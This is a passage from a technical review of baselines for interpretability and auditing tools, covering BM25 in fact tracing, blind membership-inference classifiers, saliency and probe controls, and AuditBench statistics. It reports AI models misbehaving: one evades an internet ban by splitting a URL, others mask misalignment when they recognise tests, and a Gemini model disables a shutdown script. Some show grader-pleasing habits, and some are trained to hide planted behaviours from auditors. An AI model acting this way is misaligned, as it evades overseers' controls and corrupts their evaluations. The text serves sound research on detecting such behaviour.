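| The behavior really depends on the words | Replace those words in the training data and retrain | The behavior changes |

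Labels clearly explain some results, such as BM25's perfect score on reflexive pronouns in Sindlinger and colleagues' test. The evidence is mixed for FTRACE-TREx. Its labels somewhat favor word matching, but BM25 had an even larger lead on C4, which doesn't use such labels. Nobody has reworded the names in a set of real facts. The closest test is FTRACE-SYNTH, where Akyürek and colleagues varied the names of invented entities and BM25 lost.

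Tools that read activations have a similar problem when the text already answers the question, and the test there is a text-only control.

The evidence that supporting documents differ from influential ones is strongest in fact tracing, because it comes from retraining. On FTRACE-TREx, EK-FAC found far fewer of the labelled examples than BM25, yet removing the examples it ranked highest lowered accuracy more. LESS and RepSim showed the same pattern with the harmful conversations in *DATE-LM*. A benchmark that scored only retrieval would have ranked the methods in the wrong order for anyone who wanted to change the model.

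This can't explain BM25's lead on the invented functions in CATT, where the model had no other source for the answer. Errors in the estimate caused that gap, since Yu and colleagues closed it without changing the data or the model. The number of documents that stated each fact mattered much more than the number of different facts the model learned.

Yeh and colleagues had found another source of noise in a small news classifier. Its bias parameters (constants added to a layer's output) made up 102 of about 21,000 parameters, not counting the word vectors. Nearly every training example pushes these constants up or down, but the effects mostly cancel, so the constants barely change. They still contributed more to the total size of the gradients than all the other parameters combined. When the gradient calculation left them out, removing the top-ranked examples had an effect of 0.065 instead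 of 0.036. A method can therefore do worse than word matching because of a few parameters that have little to do with the behavior.

There is less evidence about planted vocabulary. It comes mainly from Anthropic's game, where keyword search worked for general terms about AI but rarely for the odd behaviors. AuditBench plants each behavior in two ways, which would allow a proper test, but nobody has published a text search of its training data.

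Word matching sometimes correctly identifies the cause of a model's behavior, as Nadkarni and colleagues found when they replaced the training examples BM25 had chosen and retrained the model. Famous quotations are an even clearer case. When Grosse and colleagues traced six well-known passages, the most influential training texts always contained the passage itself.

They also used TF-IDF to preselect candidates for some of their searches. They estimated that, for most queries, they would have to scan about 5 million unselected texts to find ten as influential as the best ten on the TF-IDF shortlist. That makes word overlap a useful guide to influence, but unlike the retraining results, this comparison is partly circular, because shared tokens raise the influence scores.

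One tie fits none of the five explanations. When *DATE-LM* compared ways of choosing pretraining data, BM25 tied with gradient similarity, and even directly measured influence did hardly any better. Before asking why two methods tie, it's worth checking whether a better method could score noticeably higher on the test.

### Earlier benchmarks with the same problem

Language researchers had learned to distrust this kind of score some years earlier. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for about 67% of the pairs in SNLI and 53% in MultiNLI, two standard datasets. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The people who wrote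 the hypotheses had left clues, such as using "nobody" when they needed a contradiction, so a model could score well without comparing the sentences. Researchers call such tests partial-input baselines, because the classifier sees too little of the input to do the task properly.

Membership inference had the same problem on a larger scale. It aims to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data, for example to detect copyrighted books. A typical method, called an attack, measures how well the model predicts the text. To test attacks on models with secret training data, researchers collected texts that were probably in the data (members) and others that couldn't have been (non-members), often because they appeared after the model was trained.

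In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) predicted which texts were in a model's training data ("members") without using the model. They trained classifiers on word counts, picked out words or characters typical of members, or looked for dates in the text. On each of the eight datasets they tried, one of these blind methods beat the best published attack. The table shows six of the datasets. "Found at 1%" is the share of members a method finds while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, and AUC is the probability that a random member ranks above a random non-member. All scores are percentages.

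| Dataset | Clue the blind method used | Measure | Best attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, Wikipedia pages | Words typical of older events | Found at 5% | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| BookMIA, books | Words typical of older books | AUC | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Preprints, all earlier months against March 2023 | Years of the papers cited | Found at 1% | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| Preprints, February against March 2023 | Words that go in and out of fashion | Found at 1% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
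| LAION-MI, image captions | Characters that a translation program never produces | Found at 1% | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Project Gutenberg, old books | Details of file format | Found at 1% | 18.8 | 55.1 |

The last two datasets are the most informative because their makers had tried to match members and non-members. For Gutenberg, they chose books first published in the same period. But the non-members were added to the website later, when links in the books' opening notes ended in ".html" instead of ".htm". When Das and colleagues used only the text of the books, the blind method still found 16.6% of the members.

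The comparison was uneven because the blind classifiers learned from labelled members and non-members, which many attacks don't get. Some of their wins are also tiny. But the result doesn't depend on the blind method being a better attack. If a classifier can score 94.7 without using the model, an attack's score of 43.2 is no evidence that the attack learned anything from the model.

At about the same time, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024, *SoK*) ran a bag-of-words classifier on six datasets used in more than ten papers, and it often beat the published attacks. They recommended going back to randomization, under which a blind method can only guess. This could mean using models whose developers had set aside a random part of the data, or inserting random sequences into the training data.

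*Excess Separability* (2026) recounts a test by Duan and colleagues under those conditions, using the Pile, a text collection with an official test set. The attacks did barely better than chance on models with up to 12 billion parameters, partly because the models had seen most texts only about once.

Some newer benchmarks account for differences between members and non-members. *CheckMIABench* (2026) builds cleaner splits for two families of open models and checks them with blind baselines. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) sorts earlier benchmarks by how they chose members and non-members, and controls for other differences between the two groups. Other researchers still use the old datasets. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) tests its attack on WikiMIA and on MIMIR, a filtered version of the Pile split. On MIMIR, using the model's loss alone gives an AUC of 84 to 88 for code but only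 54 to 57 for general web pages. Meeus and colleagues had warned that the filtering could make members and non-members differ again, so the high score for code may not come from memorization alone.

Fact tracing has similarly adopted invented facts, lexical distractors and checks by retraining, but BM25's success there means something somewhat different from a blind method's success in membership inference. In membership inference, a blind method should score no better than chance, so any success points to a flaw in the data. In fact tracing, a supporting document has to be about the fact, which often involves sharing words with the query. BM25's success is therefore legitimate if the question is where the data state a fact, and is a problem only when someone takes the score as evidence of what the model learned from the text. The rules that beat language models at scoring SAE features without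 reading the descriptions are closer to the membership case, because the position of a mark has nothing to do with a description's quality.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "no model access" also covers methods that ignore the description or the activations they are supposed to judge. Several cases have more than one cause, and the last column gives the best-supported one.

| Case | Sense in which the rival was cheap | Who won | Best-supported cause |
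|---|---|---|---|
| FTRACE-TREx, finding sentences | BM25: no model access | BM25 | Query and evidence share names, which the labels partly reward |
| FTRACE-TREx, retraining | BM25: no model access | EK-FAC | Influential sentences often don't state the fact |
| FTRACE-SYNTH | BM25: no model access; RepSim: no gradients | TracIn, with RepSim close behind | Names vary, so words don't match |
| C4 | BM25: no model access | BM25 at retrieval, TrackStar on the tail-patch test | Supporting and influential passages differ |
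| CATT, functions | BM25: no model access | BM25, then a tie after the repair | Noisy estimate |
| Reflexive pronouns | BM25: no model access | BM25 | Labels based on the same pronouns |
| *DATE-LM*, swapped answers | RepSim: no gradients | Tie at finding examples, gradients after retraining | Examples with the same label differ in influence |
| *DATE-LM*, pretraining data | BM25: no model access | Tie | Almost nothing to gain |
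| AxBench, detecting concepts | Word counts: no model access | Tie with the best SAE feature | Different models wrote the two classes |
| Probes against SAEs | Probe: no large tool to train | Probe, on average | The SAE loses some of the information |
| Scoring feature descriptions | Simple rules: no model access | Simple rules | Shortcuts in how the test was built |
| Early activation verbalizers | Text-only reader: no tool to train | Tie or text-only reader | The text was enough to answer the questions |
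| Anthropic's auditing game | Text search: no model access | No clear winner against SAEs | Planted documents described the behavior |
| AuditBench | Prompting: inputs and outputs only | Batch prompting | The agent made poor use of other tools |
| Membership inference | Blind classifier: no model access | Blind classifier | Members and non-members differed in date or format |

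## Baselines an auditing tool should have to beat

An auditing tool can produce convincing output without using anything the model has learned. Researchers had already found this problem in heat maps for image classifiers and in probes, and the checks they designed also apply to auditing tools.

### Running the tool on a randomized model

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's answer. People often judged these maps by eye, and a method seemed to work if its map for a photo of a bird highlighted the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that an edge detector produces strikingly similar pictures. An edge detector marks only sharp changes in the image and has no access to the classifier or its training data, much as BM25 has no access to a language model.

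They proposed two tests:

- Replace the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compute the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the classifier learned.
- Shuffle the labels in the training data, train a new classifier until it has memorized more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with the original's. If they match, the maps don't depend on the real relationship between images and labels.

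Plain gradients passed both tests. A popular variant called Guided Backpropagation failed, and its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible in their maps after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, although the signed values soon had no correlation with the original ones. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two pixels, a black one (0) and a bright one (10). With learned weights of 3 and 1, the gradient is (3, 1) and gradient times input is (0, 10). With random weights of −1 and −2, the gradient is (−1, −2) and the product is (0, −20). The product picks out the bright pixel both times, because the black pixel's entry is zero whatever the weights are. Changing the weights changes only the sign and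 size of the bright pixel's entry.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights can make a network's gradients noisier, depending on how the researcher draws the weights. A map might then change, and so pass, only because it contains more noise.

The original model, before anyone planted a behavior, is a better control for an audit than a fully random language model, which writes nonsense that almost any tool would detect. An agent in AuditBench gets ten guesses, and people might suspect any chatbot of some of the 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery and self-promotion. An agent that listed ten common worries about AI would therefore sometimes be right without any evidence. Running the same auditing agent on the unmodified Llama and scoring its guesses against all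 14 behaviors would show how often this happens.

### Giving a probe random labels

A probe with high accuracy may be reading a property from the model's activations, or it may have memorized the answers from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. In their control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. If the real task is to name parts of speech, "Warsaw" might always count as a verb. The language model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. They then define

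selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows their results for ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe for parts of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large one can memorize nearly any labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

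*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a good objection to selectivity as a measure. It describes a probe that scored 74% on the control task, although other tests suggested that the probe learned little on its own. The model's representations can help a probe learn even random labels. An activation usually identifies its word, for example, which makes the labels easier to memorize. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels and doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity.

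A control should also preserve any shortcut the probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing position alone. The control therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

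*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Suppose every deceptive text in a dataset happens to contain the word "secretly". A probe that detects only this word will be highly selective, because it will get the real labels right and do badly on random ones. A bag-of-words classifier would expose the problem.

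### A graded list of controls

Several groups have proposed parts of a standard for baselines. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. Zhong and colleagues want every white-box tool compared with a black-box baseline that has the same budget and access to the same exchanges with the model. They warn that without this comparison, a tool may get credit for information the model would have given anyway.

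The table combines these proposals with others. The grades, their order, and the entries marked as inferences are all inferred from the comparisons of cheap and expensive methods.

| Grade | Control | What beating it shows | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random selection, random labels, or the same tool with random parts | The output isn't an artifact of the method | Published: Adebayo and colleagues, Hewitt and Liang, Korznikov and colleagues |
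| 1 | The same tool on the unmodified model | The tool responds to the hidden behavior | Inference |
| 2 | Keyword, BM25 and embedding search over any training data the auditor has | The tool finds evidence that a text search misses | Published for data attribution: *DATE-LM*. Inference for audits |
| 3 | A capable language model that reads the same text without activations | The activations add information | Published for tools that describe activations. Inference for other tools |
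| 4 | A linear probe, difference-in-means or RepSim | The extra complexity is worthwhile | Published: Google DeepMind |
| 5 | An agent with chat access and an equal budget | The tool helps an auditor find the behavior | Published: Zhong and colleagues |
| 6 | The same agent, on models whose explanations are false | The tool still helps when the model's words mislead | Published: Zhong and colleagues |

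Failing at grade 1 should rule a tool out, because its output has little to do with the model or the behavior. Losing at a higher grade matters only to auditors who could use the winning method. An outside auditor without the training data can't run BM25 on it, so a tool that loses to BM25 may still be the best one available. Grades 2, 3 and 5 are the most relevant for a tool meant to discover unlabelled behaviors.

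### Rules for a fair comparison

A tool that needs the model's weights should have to beat the best method available to someone who has those weights. Wang and colleagues point out that an auditor with the weights could almost certainly also prompt the model and read its reasoning, so researchers should test white-box tools together with black-box access. Everything except the tool should stay the same across the comparison. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues gave all their agents the same two language models and the same prompts, and *DATE-LM* takes only a list of scores from each attribution method and handles the rest of the test itself.

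It is harder to tune the tool and the baseline equally. Sheshadri and colleagues developed AuditBench's tools on 12 of the 56 models, covering six of the 14 behaviors, and included those behaviors in their reported results. One of the 12 is the model that criticizes AI regulation, their main example of an SAE helping the agent. They tuned the tools with quick tests of the output, not full audits, so the tools may have gained only a small advantage, but results from the other eight behaviors alone would be a cleaner test. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours and $600 improving their best white-box method through 78 variants, which raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. A fair comparison would give a purely black-box method the same effort. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for probes by giving the control probe the same capacity and training budget as the real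 one.

Compute should include everything that produces evidence. AuditBench's limit of 25,000 tokens per audit doesn't count the output of tools. The batch prompting tools therefore gave the agent many extra answers, and the work of a second language model, at no cost to its budget. Some of their large lead over plain chat may come from this extra evidence. Wang and colleagues instead charged their auditor two turns of conversation for each use of a white-box tool. The cost of training a tool should also count, spread over the audits that use it:

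cost per audit = training cost / number of audits + running cost

Finally, a tool can be worth having even if it does worse than chat on average. What matters is

added value = success with chat and the tool − success with the same budget spent on chat alone

The Petri summaries in AuditBench are a good example. They slightly lowered the agent's overall success rate. Suppose an auditor can run two audits and succeeds if either one finds the behavior. The table shows the estimated success rate, based on the results for two of the behaviors and assuming that the audits of each behavior are independent.

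| Behavior | Chat, one audit | Petri, one audit | Chat twice | Chat once, Petri once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong views on animal welfare | 94% | 58% | 99.6% | 97% |
| Deferring to users' mistakes | 27% | 64% | 46% | 74% |

For example, chat and Petri both miss the deference in 0.73 × 0.36 = 26% of cases, so at least one of them finds it in the other 74%. Using each once is far better for that behavior and only slightly worse for the other. Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviors to show the contrast, so the benefit across all 14 behaviors is probably smaller.

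### Why 896 audits are fewer than they seem

With plain chat, AuditBench's agent succeeded in 35.5% of 896 audits, or 16 for each of the 56 models. If all the audits were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.355 × 0.645 / 896) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 32% to 39%. But audits of the same behavior tend to succeed or fail together, as the 94% and 27% in the table above show, so a 64th audit for animal welfare is very weak evidence of how the agent would do on a fifteenth behavior.

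Suppose the true success rate varies between behaviors with a standard deviation of 30 points, which is an assumption but a plausible one given those two results. With 14 behaviors, the standard error is then about

30 / √14 = 8 points

and the interval runs from about 18% to 53%. Extra audits of the same models barely help. One audit per model would give a standard error of about 9.4 points, 16 give 8.1, and an unlimited number would still leave 8.0. Halving the error would take four times as many behaviors. An error of 1.6 points or less is right only for a question about these particular 56 models.

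Comparing two tools on the same behaviors can help a great deal, because the difference in difficulty between behaviors then cancels out. Here is an example with made-up success rates:

| Behavior | Chat | Chat and tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| B | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| C | 30% | 45% | 15 |
| D | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| Average | 47.5% | 57.5% | 10 |

The four gains average 10 points and have a standard deviation of 4.1, so the standard error of their average is 4.1 / √4, or about 2 points. If we instead treated the two columns of success rates as unrelated samples, the standard error would be about 24 points and the gain would look like noise.

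Pairing helps much less if a tool's effect varies widely from one behavior to another. With 14 behaviors, the smallest average gain that we could distinguish from zero depends on that variation:

| Standard deviation of the gain across behaviors | Standard error | Smallest gain with a 95% interval above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 10 points | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| 20 points | 5.3 | 11.5 |
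| 30 points | 8.0 | 17.3 |

Batch text continuation's 22.5-point lead over plain chat would hold up even in the last row. Petri's overall deficit of 4.6 points is much less certain, because its effect ranged from a gain of 37 points on one behavior to a loss of 36 on another. The white-box tools other than honesty steering averaged about three points above plain chat. That lead would be convincing only if their effect were nearly the same for every behavior, but it varied considerably even between training methods.

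### Which comparisons a 2026 system card includes

Developers now audit real models with tools that examine the models' internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes a large audit of this kind. During most of post-training, Anthropic ran probes for dishonesty, reward hacking and other concerns on every transcript. An agent with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) then searched the most worrying transcripts for places where the activations didn't fit the model's stated reasoning.

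The card's individual case studies don't include a text-only comparison, and some of them needed one. In one, the model got around a ban on internet access by splitting a web address into pieces. The NLA described a trick to bypass the filter, which a careful reader could also have inferred from the pieces visible in the model's command. In another, the NLA described a user as abusive. That word appears nowhere in the conversation, but the user had sworn at the model and wished to physically shake it, so many readers would have chosen the same word.

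In a third case, the model gave up on an exhaustive search after a single tool call. The NLA's description included a token budget about to run out, though 2.43 million tokens remained. Someone reading only the text would have had less reason to guess this motive. Anthropic warns that an NLA's description shows what the model associates with a situation, not that the model acts on that association.

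The card has better comparisons for grader awareness, meaning signs in the activations that the model is thinking about how its work will be scored. Anthropic ran the NLA on 50 random tokens per coding transcript and compared the results with several simpler methods:

- A black-box monitor of the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer transcripts. However, it looked only for references to instructions that didn't exist, which is a narrower target, and nobody knows the true number.
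- Simple probes, made by subtracting the activations for pairs of short prompts, broadly agreed with the NLA.
- SAEs failed to measure grader awareness at all.

Anthropic also tested whether these representations affect behavior. Steering the model away from grader awareness reduced habits that graders seemed to reward, such as announcing that it had followed the user's instructions. The grade 1 control was a vector made from two sentences about a train arriving and leaving.

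Claude decided whether a transcript showed unstated grader awareness by reading a summary of it, the relevant NLA explanations and some of the surrounding text. An easy comparison to add at grade 3 would be to run the same judge without the NLA explanations. This would show how many of these transcripts it could identify from the text and the type of task alone.

### Proxy tasks or insurance

Researchers disagree about how much a loss to a simple baseline should count against a white-box tool. Google DeepMind's team wants to judge interpretability by proxy tasks, measurable problems on today's models that stand in for a real safety goal. The team worked on SAEs for much of 2024, often to improve reconstruction, and says it learned far more about their usefulness from practical tasks.

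Simple methods succeeded in two cases. In the first, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When a vector for test awareness was subtracted from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. DeepMind's researchers read its reasoning, concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it, and rewrote the prompt to give shutdown priority, after which the model always complied. The first case required access to activations, so preferring simple methods doesn't rule out white-box ones.

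*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that once researchers measure success by task performance, they work on improving the numbers instead of understanding the model. DeepMind's position partly answers this, because a proxy task can itself test understanding, for example by asking researchers to predict which change to a prompt will stop a behavior. DeepMind also accepts that a proxy can be optimized too hard. For example, a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now".

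The opposing argument is that auditors may need white-box tools for future models. Prompting works well on current models partly because they often reveal what they are doing. If a future model hid its aims, its words and its behavior under test might give auditors nothing useful, leaving only its activations as evidence. On this view, white-box tools are expected to lose on models that hide little, and that loss is weak evidence of how they would do on a model that hides its aims.

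The Pando test by Zhong and colleagues is a small version of this situation. The table shows how accurately each method predicted a model's other decisions, in percent, with margins of error of about two points. RelP is a refined gradient method.

| Information used | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
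| Decisions and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Decisions and RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions only, vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Reading the model's reasons is the best method when they are true, beating RelP by 2.4 points, but it trails RelP by 5.6 points when they are false. An auditor who had to choose one of the two should choose RelP if more than 30% of the models gave false reasons (2.4 / (2.4 + 5.6)). This supports the argument for RelP as insurance against false reasons, but not the same argument for SAEs.

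The best reply to the insurance argument is that white-box tools have to work when a model is hiding something. In AuditBench, they did worse on average than plain chat on the models with the stricter training against confession. Defenders can answer that researchers trained those models not to confess, and that a model that chose to hide something might look different inside. That's true, but it applies equally to every white-box tool, so it gives no reason to trust any particular one.

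The best reply to DeepMind's side is that a proxy task favors black-box methods if the model's text reveals the answer, as Wang and colleagues found with their medical models. Both sides could accept tests like those in the last column of the table, where the text is misleading. Losing to a black-box method should count heavily against a tool on those tests, but only slightly when the model's text accurately explains its behavior.

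Even in that column, RelP's lead depends on which baseline it is compared with. The last row comes from a program that takes a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten known decisions, without using the model's activations, gradients or stated reasons. It scored 78.5, practically the same as RelP. The program had an unfair advantage because it was limited to decision trees and the hidden rule was one, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't know. But its score shows that the ten decisions contained more information than the language model had extracted from them.
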